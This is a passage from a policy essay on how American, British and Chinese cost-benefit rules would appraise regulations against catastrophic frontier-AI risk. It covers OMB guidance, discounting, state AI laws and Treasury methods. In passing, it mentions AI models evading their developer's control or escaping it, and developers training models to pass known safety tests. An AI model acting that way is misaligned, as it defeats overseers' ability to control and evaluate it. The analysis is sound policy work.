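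Break-even analysis is less likely to be enough for an expensive rule. In a memorandum on the 2003 guidelines, OMB listed among their main innovations "formal probability analysis" for rules whose yearly effects exceed a billion dollars. The agency must then estimate a range of possible benefits and costs and attach a probability to each. If it has no data, it can question experts, for example by the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used. An agency would draw on estimates like theirs and those of the Forecasting Research Institute, and the resulting range would be enormous. So an AI rule that costs billions, which may be the only kind able to prevent a catastrophe, has to rest on probabilities that experts don't agree on, while a cheap one can rely on a break-even figure.

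In 2003, OMB also told agencies to generally assume risk neutrality, which means judging uncertain outcomes by their expected value alone. An agency may depart from this assumption if it explains why, so it could give tail risks extra weight, but it would have to defend that choice to OIRA.

The sharpest contrast with Brussels is in a footnote about health and safety rules. OMB wrote that conservative assumptions, including those from "precautionary instincts", are "incompatible with benefit analyses", because they push the estimated benefits above their expected value. A toxicologist who isn't sure how poisonous a chemical is may assume the worst to protect people. If economists then use that assumption to count the deaths avoided, the total will be too high. Officials who do this for every hazard will spend most on the hazards whose assessors were most cautious, which may not be the ones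 that kill the most people.

Several AI developers made an assumption of this kind when they added safeguards against misuse that their tests could not rule out. That may have been sensible, but an economist preparing an estimate could not assume that misuse will happen because tests cannot rule it out. The footnote applies only to the estimate, so a cabinet secretary who has seen an honest one may still prefer the safer option and say so.

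### What OMB changed in 2023 and then restored

The Biden administration replaced the 2003 text with OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which agencies used for just over a year. Several of its changes affect how an agency would treat the million-death warning.

| Question | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Should analysts assume that people are indifferent to risk? | Yes, unless the agency explains why not | Not by default; include risk aversion where practicable and appropriate |
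| How should they treat harm to people abroad? | Report it separately | Usually leave it out of the main analysis, but include it in certain cases |
| What is the yearly discount rate? | 3% and 7% | 2% for the first 30 years |
| What if an important benefit has no number? | Carry out a break-even analysis | Consider carrying one out |

OMB wrote in 2023 that analysts should not exclude an effect just because its size is highly uncertain. Leaving out a benefit is the same as estimating it at zero, and a rough estimate from the available evidence will often be more accurate. OMB added that agencies should be particularly careful with "highly speculative" effects, but did not say how to distinguish these from highly uncertain ones. An agency that could not estimate probabilities could present several scenarios instead. In a note on catastrophic events, OMB suggested that it may be appropriate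 to count the long-run effects on future generations as well as the effects on immediate victims.

OMB dropped the words about precautionary instincts, but the circular did not become precautionary. OMB still warned that a worst-case figure given without a central estimate tends to overstate a rule's benefits.

The change on risk aversion could have mattered more. People who buy fire insurance pay more, on average, than they get back, because they want to avoid ruin. OMB suggested that analysts could adjust for this by multiplying the expected loss by

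([p·α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1) ÷ (pα − p)

Here p is the probability of the loss, α is the share of income a person would have left, and ε measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person's income rises. OMB's default for ε was 1.4, which gives a multiplier of about 1.6 for a 1% chance of losing half one's income and about 4 for a 1% chance of losing nine-tenths. The multiplier therefore gives a rule against ruinous events a much larger estimated benefit than a risk-neutral analysis would.

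The formula is no use for the worst outcomes because, as α approaches zero, it implies that a person would give up almost all of their income to avoid the loss, however improbable. OMB conceded that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid unprecedented risks, or risks that fall mainly on future generations.

Counting effects abroad can greatly change a rule's estimated benefits. If an epidemic killed a million people spread evenly over the world's population, about 41,000 of them would live in the United States. Under OMB's 2003 approach, agencies include only those deaths, valued at roughly $530 billion, in the main analysis and report the rest in a separate table. In 2023 OMB kept the American focus as the usual starting point but let agencies include effects on foreigners in the main analysis when, for example, doing so might encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.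 An agency could have made that argument for frontier AI, since a dangerous model released in one country soon becomes available in others.

How much a distant catastrophe counts depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future benefits to compare them with present ones. Preventing $1 million of harm in 2050 is worth about $620,000 today at a rate of 2%, $490,000 at 3% and less than $200,000 at 7%.

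Nine outside economists and lawyers reviewed OMB's draft, which proposed a discount rate of 1.7%, and they wrote more about the rate than about any other subject. Blomquist (2025), one of the nine, compares their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. Most thought 1.7% too low and too precise. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale wanted 2% and opposed a return to the old pair of rates. Christina Romer of Berkeley favoured a rate between 2% and 3%, and Blomquist thought it should be at least twice the draft rate. Joseph Aldy of Harvard accepted a lower rate but wanted agencies to show results at more than one. OMB settled on 2%.

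The reviewers also disagreed with OMB about weighting, which counts a dollar as worth more when a poor person gains or loses it. Gillingham supported weighting as an option, but he and several others did not want agencies to use it in their main estimates. Joseph Cordes of George Washington University argued that politicians should make that judgement because it is subjective. OMB kept the weighting, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it also kept its global view of effects.

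Blomquist concludes that OMB ignored a near-consensus against its changes on discounting, weighting and geographical scope. He chose the quotations himself and admits he may have misread some colleagues, but the comments on discounting support his conclusion. Don Kenkel, another economist, welcomed many of the updates but objected that the draft departed from standard practice on effects without a dollar value. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) still thinks, with caveats, that the old text needed revising. The administration that took office in 2025 restored all of the 2003 text, including the parts that the critics had wanted to update.

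### OIRA and the ten-for-one rule

When the department finishes its draft, OIRA reviews it, normally within 90 days, and may send it back if the analysis is poor. But OIRA is part of the president's office. Stuart Shapiro, who worked at OIRA from 1998 to 2003, wrote in The Regulatory Review that when analysis contradicted what a president wanted, the president "almost always won out".

Since January 2025 the department has had to pass a second test, set by Executive Order 14192, which the Federal Register published as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the savings from the repeals must cover the new rule's costs. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules minus these savings had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, OMB's director gives each agency a yearly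 cost allowance, which can be positive or negative.

Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, explained how the accounting works in memorandum M-25-20, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). In his example, an agency that saves $200 million through ten repeals and then issues a rule costing $150 million may keep the remaining $50 million as a credit toward a later rule. An agency that has nothing left to repeal may ask OMB to let it use another agency's credits.

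Suppose the AI testing rule costs $150 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. It easily passes the test in Executive Order 12866. Under Executive Order 14192, the department must also find ten rules to repeal and $150 million of savings, and the rule's benefits do not reduce either figure. Clark told agencies to keep their usual accounting categories. If the department has always classed avoided medical bills as a benefit of safety rules, it therefore cannot count the hospital costs of a prevented epidemic toward the $150 million.

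The order exempts regulations that concern national security, but Clark made the exemption narrow, so even a rule about biological weapons might not qualify. The benefit-cost analysis must show that improving security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip public comment. A department that has spent a year drafting a rule would have trouble claiming that it could not wait for comments. A looser exemption for emergencies usually just gives the agency more time to find its ten repeals. A department that adopted the EU's testing duties may also have to offset their costs, even though it was following a foreign standard.

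### Does the old test still decide anything?

Fraas and colleagues argue that these requirements in effect make agencies compare costs with cost savings instead of with benefits. In their view, Executive Order 14219, signed in February 2025, departs further from benefit-cost analysis by directing agencies to find rules they judge unlawful and repeal them without the usual analysis. OIRA memorandum M-25-36, issued in October 2025, cut the review of deregulatory rules to 28 days, and to 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face.

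One of their examples is the EPA's January 2026 limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. The EPA reported the costs in dollars but declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits, saying that the estimates were too uncertain. Researchers have studied the health effects of air pollution for decades, and the EPA had valued such benefits for about 30 years. An agency that omits those benefits because they are uncertain would find it much easier to omit the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe.

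Shapiro similarly concluded that M-25-36 in effect tells OIRA to ignore analysis showing that a repeal would do more harm than good. He also expects the damage to spread to both parties, because a future president who favours strict rules will see little reason to demand analysis that the previous administration skipped. By November 2026 another critic, Farber (2026), was writing in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies seemed to overlook important benefits of the rules they were repealing.

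The administration rejects this account. In M-25-20, Clark wrote that Executive Order 12866 "remains the primary governing EO" and that agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs, for repeals as well as new rules. The administration argues for the cap first on the ground that the burden of rules accumulates. Each rule may look worthwhile alone, but small firms can't read thousands of them, let alone follow them. It also argues that agencies have strong reasons to add rules and little reason to remove old ones. On this view, a regulatory budget makes an agency choose among worthwhile rules that other people must pay for, just as a spending budget makes a department choose among worthwhile projects.

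Clark also complained that the "ossification of the regulatory process" slowed agencies down and burdened the president's agenda, in a passage quoted by The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). But in OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, he encouraged agencies to build a strong record for their repeals. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* lists the arguments he suggested they use, including the gain in private freedom and the uncertainty of the forecasts that justified the old rules.

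The administration's Council of Economic Advisers recommends stronger cost-benefit analysis alongside regulatory budgets in its 2026 report and projects large long-run savings, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Owens, in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, credits two independent agencies with cutting regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. He works for Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for deregulation. He also wants Congress to write Executive Order 12866 into law, so at least some supporters of the cap want to keep the older cost-benefit test as well.

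The argument about freedom is the weakest part. Another Notice & Comment post points out that when a rule stops people from buying or making something, economists normally count the loss among the rule's costs. If an agency repeals the rule, claims those costs as savings and then adds a benefit for restored freedom, it has probably counted the same thing twice.

The administration is right that the old test still applies in law, and Fraas and colleagues don't deny it. But a new rule now has to meet the cap as well, and its benefits count only toward the old test. For AI, the cap matters more than the fast repeals, because there are few federal rules on frontier models to repeal. Fraas and colleagues also admit that earlier presidents pushed through favoured rules with inadequate analysis, and they fault the Biden administration for rewriting OMB's guidance to suit its social policies, which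 makes it harder to dismiss them as partisans. They would like Congress to have one of its own agencies estimate the effects of major rules and repeals.

### What a court would look at

A developer that objects to the final rule can sue. Executive Order 12866 gives it no rights, so it would argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the department acted arbitrarily. Judges read an economic analysis closely when an agency has relied on it. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on electing company directors because the commission had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects, which its statute required it to consider.

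Judges tend to defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This precedent would help a department defend its account of how a model might assist an attacker.

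The closest American counterpart to the *Pfizer* ruling is a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. Four justices held that the government had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the exposure limit. They said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08% if AI progress is slow, which is close to one in a thousand, and 1% if it is rapid, which is ten times higher than one in a thousand. The justices were interpreting a workplace safety law, so their decision would not bind a court reading another statute. A judge might also give less weight to a survey than to measurements of exposed workers.

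The same standards apply when agencies repeal rules. In a paper summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *A Smarter Approach to Deregulation*, Schoonover and Viscusi note that courts have repeatedly rejected reversals that skipped required steps or ignored contrary evidence. They argue that the ten-for-one requirement has no basis in statute and propose using cost-benefit analysis to pick the rules most worth repealing.

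### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The federal government did propose one rule aimed at frontier models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft that would require companies to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. The bureau wanted to know how companies protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found, including whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. It based the proposal on the Defense Production Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

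The bureau estimated the burden at about 5,000 hours a year across all companies and thought no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds. If an hour of staff time costs $150, that is $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of 15 companies. The rule was so far below the $100 million line that the bureau did not need to put a value on catastrophes. It described the benefits in words, as information the government needed for national defence.

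The rule was so cheap that it would have easily passed a break-even analysis, but the result would have been somewhat irrelevant because reports don't stop attacks themselves. They are useful only if officials learn something from them and act on it. OMB noted in 2023 that economists have well-developed tools for valuing information. To use those tools, the bureau would have needed some idea of what it might do with what it learned, and it had proposed no further rule.

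President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, before the bureau had issued a final rule. Nobody had shown that the reporting cost more than it was worth. A department proposing the same rule now would probably have to identify ten others to repeal, just as it would for a rule costing billions. OIRA can exempt rules with trivial costs, but the example Clark gave of such a rule cost $50,000 in total.

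### Ways around the circular

Export controls are the executive branch's most direct way around Circular A-4. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual public comment procedure and from most court review. General export rules for commercial products still go to OIRA, but an order to a single company most likely does not. In June 2026 the government could therefore cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models without having to publish an estimate of what this would cost or prevent. Speed and secrecy are sometimes good reasons for acting this way, but they leave nobody outside the government able to check whether officials considered a cheaper alternative.

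State legislatures have acted too. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

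This definition covers both parts of the million-death warning, and its threshold for deaths is twenty thousand times lower. Legislators set no minimum probability. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, explain how they applied it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may still release a model that others consider dangerous, as long as they have been honest about how they assessed it. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

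New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of 50 people. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law's duties were due to begin on January 1, 2027.

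A developer cannot avoid either law by showing that compliance costs more than the harm it prevents. The companies' main hope of avoiding these laws is the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that fifty sets of rules would hold the industry back. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress to do so.

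## The United Kingdom: value for money and official judgement

British officials may recommend a rule even if its measured costs exceed its measured benefits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* describes value for money as a "balanced judgement" about how best to use public resources to achieve an objective. Officials put a price on the effects they can, describe the others in numbers or words, and base their advice to ministers on all of them.

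The best reason for this approach is that some of a policy's most important effects are the hardest to price. Economists can price a faster train journey because passengers' choices reveal what an hour is worth to them. Nobody buys or sells a lower chance that a terrorist obtains a new pathogen. A government that counted only the effects it could price might keep improving its railways and neglect its defences. Pricing the effects that can be priced keeps the main advantage of the American method, since ministers can still compare what each option costs.

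Defenders can also argue that ministers are the right people to decide. How much safety is worth is partly a question of values, and ministers, unlike economists, answer to Parliament for their values. The judges in *Pfizer* gave much the same reason for letting politicians overrule scientists. Leaving the decision to ministers also has a practical advantage for frontier AI, because a minister who finds a warning credible can act before experts agree on a probability.

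However, the method can support almost any conclusion about a large and uncertain danger. Two honest officials could follow the rules and read the same evidence, yet make opposite recommendations because they weighed national security differently.

### From a warning to a shortlist

Suppose ministers are considering a law that would make developers submit their most capable models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing team, before supplying them in Britain. AISI would check whether the models could help someone with biological weapons. Officials would have to appraise the law in a regulatory impact assessment, which the government should publish when it lays the legislation before Parliament.

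Officials start with the case for change, which explains why the government needs to act and why businesses can't solve the problem themselves. The Treasury's list of market failures includes harm to strangers, which an American agency would also cite. Officials then set out a theory of change, the chain of causes from the rule to the result. Here the testers find a dangerous ability, the developer removes it or withholds the model, and an attacker doesn't get its help. The last step is the weakest because the attacker may be able to download another model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights.

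Officials compare every option with "business as usual", which includes work already under way. AISI already tests models by voluntary agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, the AI minister said that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026). The law would therefore get credit only for tests that would not happen otherwise. The Treasury warns that overestimating the risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and that underestimating them has the opposite effect. When experts' estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude, officials will find it hard to tell which mistake they are making.

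Politicians, rather than economists, usually choose the objective, and its wording may decide the outcome before anyone estimates a cost. Objectives have to be specific and measurable, which rules out "reduce the risk of AI catastrophe". Apart from business as usual, an option that fails to meet the objective cannot reach the shortlist, however cheap it is. Voluntary testing might be enough if the objective is to keep the government informed about dangerous abilities, but not if it is to keep models with those abilities off the British market. Compulsory testing would also fail to meet that second objective if it came with no power to act on the results.

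The Treasury recommends drawing up the longlist by splitting the options into five categories: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. For AI, the options for "solution" might be guidance, a duty to report, a duty to undergo testing, or a licence, and those for "delivery" might be AISI, an existing regulator or private testers. Officials and outside experts discuss the options in workshops, rate each one green, amber or red, and write down why. They also look for unintended consequences, such as developers training a model to pass a known test, and for anything an option depends on that the government does not control. For example, a British testing law depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in Britain.

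About five options should remain: business as usual, the minimum needed to meet the objective, the option that looks best at this stage, and a more ambitious and a less ambitious version of that option.

### The appraisal summary table

Officials present the shortlist to ministers in an appraisal summary table. The shortened example below uses invented figures and covers ten years of costs and benefits in today's money. The priced benefits come from the tests helping to prevent fraud and ordinary cyberattacks.

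| | Voluntary tests (business as usual) | Duty to undergo testing | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced costs | £250 million | £750 million | £1.5 billion |
| Priced benefits | £300 million | £500 million | £600 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| National security | Government sees what companies choose to show it | Government sees every covered model | Government can also stop a dangerous model |
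| Main uncertainty | Companies may withdraw | Companies may delay British releases | Companies may skip Britain |
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers | Taxpayers and developers | Developers, and customers who wait |

Voluntary testing has a much better ratio than the duty. But the Treasury tells officials not to reject an option because its ratio falls below a particular number. An option with a ratio below one can still be value for money if its unpriced benefits are significant, although it deserves rigorous scrutiny. In this example, the duty costs £500 million more than voluntary testing and brings £200 million more in priced benefits. Ministers must therefore decide whether the extra security is worth the remaining £300 million, a figure the Treasury would call a switching value.

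When the main benefit has no price, officials can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which values only the costs in money and compares what each option delivers per pound. It suits proposals whose results can be counted. For AI, the easiest thing to count would be the number of models tested, but testing many models might not prevent any attacks.

Officials must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of government forecasts to be too hopeful, by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits. They base the correction on past forecasting errors, but no department has a record of forecasting the effects of frontier AI laws, so officials would have to use figures from elsewhere.

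The Treasury also tells officials not to use changes in national output when comparing options. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but opponents of a law can't use this figure, their most impressive, in that comparison. Officials may mention it when explaining their objectives, but to count the cost of delayed models they have to work out what particular users would lose. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

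### Deaths have a price but national security does not

The Treasury classes effects on national security as generally "unmonetisable", but officials routinely put a monetary value on deaths, which are what people fear most from a biological attack. Whether a department gives such an attack a monetary value could therefore depend on whether it presents the attack as lives lost or as a security failure.

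The choice matters a great deal because Treasury appraisals count only UK residents, with narrow exceptions such as service personnel posted abroad and the recipients of foreign aid. If an epidemic killed a million people spread evenly over the world's population, about 8,400 would live in Britain. British transport officials value a prevented death at a little over £2 million, so those deaths would come to roughly £18 billion. The same epidemic cost about $530 billion in the American calculation, because the United States has five times as many people and its agencies value each prevented death several times more highly.

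In the invented example from the start, AI raised the yearly chance of such an attack by one in 10,000. A British rule that removed all of that added risk would save lives worth £1.8 million a year. The testing duty in the table falls £250 million short of covering its costs over ten years, or roughly £30 million a year. The benefit would be larger if it also counted illness and closed businesses, or if the attack were aimed at Britain itself, but a department that relied on the monetary value of the lives saved would still have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if it described the attack as a threat to national security and let ministers judge how much that matters. This is a sensible use of the method, but it also gives a department that badly wants a rule a reason to avoid putting a price on the rule's main benefit.

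The methods officials usually use to express uncertainty also handle rare catastrophes poorly. The simplest is a central estimate with a range around it. The Treasury defines the central estimate as the most likely value, which for deaths from an AI catastrophe in any given year is zero. Officials may also report a P90 value, the level that nine out of ten cases do not exceed, but if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, that is also zero.

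The Treasury recognises that such measures often fail to capture tail risks, such as a pandemic, and tells officials to consider these risks "proportionately". Officials can use an expected value instead of the most likely one, although the Treasury concedes that the probabilities are often "challenging and subjective". It doesn't specify what the effort should be proportionate to. Its general rule is that the work on a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity and risk, but a cheap regulation against an enormous danger would call for little work based on its cost and a lot based on the risk. An official could analyse the million-death scenario for a week or cover it in a paragraph, and in either case claim to have followed the guidance.

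### Ten years for a rule, sixty for a railway

Officials normally appraise a regulation over 10 years and new infrastructure over 60. If the testing duty began in 2028, its appraisal period would end in 2038. Much of the risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates falls after that, so the standard appraisal would exclude it.

A ten-year appraisal period is defensible for AI. A test designed in 2028 may be useless by 2031, so it would make little sense to count lives saved by it in 2070. The limit also excludes the rule's later costs. But it works badly for harms that cannot be undone, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, because the benefits of preventing one in the first year continue long after the period ends. The Treasury lets departments agree a longer period for proposals with very long-lasting effects, and gives vaccination and nuclear waste storage as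 examples. A department could ask for a longer period for frontier AI too.

### The catastrophe in the discount rate

Within the period of the appraisal, officials use a discount rate of 3.5% a year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the formula:

discount rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is pure impatience, the preference for having something now rather than later, and L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. The last term reflects growth. If people's consumption rises by g each year, they will be richer in future and an extra pound will matter less to them, and μ measures how much less. The Treasury could defend other values. It cites research that puts δ between zero and 1%. One estimate of μ is 1.5, and using it would raise the rate to 4.5%.

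A larger risk of catastrophe makes future benefits count for less, because a catastrophe could prevent them from arriving. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out whatever a policy was going to deliver. A benefit of £100 due in ten years then has about a 90% chance of arriving, so it is worth about £90 today, before any discount for impatience or economic growth.

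This reasoning works for dangers that the policy cannot affect. A new hospital does not change the chance of a natural disaster, so its planners can treat that chance as fixed. The Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in an appraisal. An AI safety rule is different because it is meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and officials have to count that reduction as a benefit. If they assumed that L already covered it, they would leave out the rule's main benefit and also reduce the value of its other benefits.

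The Treasury's 1% includes disruptions less severe than extinction, along with a small premium because most policies deliver more when the country is doing well, so it is not a forecast of extinction. Read literally, it would imply a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. The premium seems to have the wrong sign for a safety rule, which is more like insurance and is worth most when incomes would otherwise collapse. (The Treasury also calls L "systemic" risk, which is unrelated to the term in the EU's AI Act.)

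For effects on life and health, the Treasury drops the growth component of the discount rate, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. The rate falls to 1.5%, and the catastrophe allowance makes up two-thirds of it. A death avoided 24 years from now counts for 70% of one avoided today, but would count for 89% without the catastrophe allowance.

In appraisals that run beyond 30 years, the rates fall to 3.0% from year 31 and 2.5% from year 76. Beyond 50 years, officials must also show the result with pure impatience removed from the rate and L kept in. The Treasury requires this because it accepts an argument from the 2006 Stern Review on climate change that impatience cannot justify large, irreversible losses for future people.

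HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) dealt mainly with complaints that the guidance held back investment outside the richest regions, but critics also said that it handled transformational change poorly. The Treasury responded by commissioning two economists to review the discount rate. It asked them eight questions, including whether L still accounts correctly for catastrophic and systemic risk, and whether to replace the whole approach with one based on the return that the money could earn elsewhere (Freeman and Groom, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026).

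Freeman and Groom's technical annexes separately examine how rare disasters affect the discount rate for a safe project and how they affect the extra return a risky project should offer. A single allowance like L does not separate these effects. The distinction matters for AI because a safety rule and a data centre would perform very differently in a disaster. The Treasury kept discretion over which recommendations to adopt, and its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes its formal response. The February guidance predates the recommendations and the response, so a department appraising an AI law should check its 3.5% against the response.

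### Planning for the reasonable worst case

Emergency planners in the same government treat rare disasters differently. For the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, meaning the worst version plausible enough to plan for. In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half of Britain's population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die if nobody takes countermeasures.

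That toll, in one country, is close to the million deaths in the AI warning. Planners use such a scenario to work out what hospitals and mortuaries would have to cope with. An official who appraised a rule by its most likely effects could mention the same pandemic only in a note on tail risks. Both approaches are reasonable for their purposes, because a planner does not have to show that spare hospital beds are worth more than extra teachers, while someone asking the Treasury to pay for the beds does.

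The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow-moving problem that wears a society down over years, and did not give it a worst-case scenario of its own. In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which also covers AI. The chronic label suits a gradual loss of trust in what people see online, but is a poor fit for a sudden event such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

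Ministers now seem to expect something more sudden. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Narayan told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. A worst-case scenario would give those officials something to prepare for, even if economists never agreed on its probability.

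### From the 2023 white paper to the Cyber Bill

The Conservative government appraised AI regulation once, for its white paper of March 2023. The impact assessment compared doing nothing with several ways of organising regulators, up to a new central AI regulator with legal requirements for AI systems. Ministers chose to rely on existing regulators, with some support from central government. The assessment is little help in weighing the million-death warning, because compulsory government testing of frontier models was not yet a realistic option to compare. It came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and months before AISI's predecessor existed.

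Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026 without passing them. Andy Burnham's government broke up the science and technology department in July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*) and gave the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. In a speech on October 12, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said the government took recent warnings from AI companies and their staff "extremely seriously" and would "legislate wherever necessary".

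The first result was a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The government proposed it on October 19 to cover AI-related cyber incidents, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

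Smith mainly objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. This objection is fair even if one supports the policy. The costs depend on which developers ministers choose and which tests they demand, so nobody could appraise the power properly until the secondary legislation appeared, and by then Parliament would already have decided whether to grant it.

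The Commons committee wanted much more. Its November report found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. The first on its list was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. Others included the lack of a legal right to test models before release and of any power to stop a release. The committee's recommendations included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If Parliament set a risk threshold, officials could appraise options against it, and ministers would have less room to decide each case afresh.

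The government rejected the central demand within three weeks. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release and warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Days before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

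In Green Book terms, Reynolds was saying that a testing law would fail because it depends on companies that Britain does not control. The objection is serious because if developers withheld their models from Britain, the government would know less about them than it does now. But the evidence suggests that developers would be more likely to delay releases than to withhold them. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and on the figures Smith cites, it still gets nearly nine releases in ten without delay. The comparison is imperfect because the EU's market is more than six times larger and its law does not make developers hand models to a government tester before release. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

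## China: political priorities, technical standards and administrative control

British ministers worry that foreign developers will withhold their models if Britain legislates alone. Chinese officials have less reason to worry about this, because most AI services used in China come from Chinese companies. Those companies' main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can order them to correct or suspend a service without first estimating the cost.

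Chinese defenders of this arrangement first argue that the government, which is pushing AI into hospitals, factories and schools, can settle the safeguards at the same time as it decides where AI will go. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state telecommunications institute CAICT, compares AI development to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to new uses and new uses spur more innovation, and calls for a "safety core" inside it. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system with safeguards built in should not have to replace it after the first accident.

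Defenders also value speed. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and issued the final version in July. The draft required model output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version only requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The US Commerce Department's much milder reporting rule, by contrast, never got beyond a draft. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the Chinese method as "small, quick steps" in a state television interview, which the Hangzhou news site carried as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, so regulators should adjust safeguards to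 risks as they find them.

The power to act without proving net benefit is most useful when experts disagree about the probabilities. A Chinese official who finds the million-death warning credible can act without deciding which expert's estimate is right. The official also does not have to prepare for a case like *Pfizer*, because Chinese courts do not hear suits to annul national regulations, although a company can challenge an order made against it.

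This freedom also makes mistakes harder to find. If officials play down a danger because it gets in the way of a growth target, outsiders have no published analysis to check for what was left out.

### A line to hold, and room for error above it

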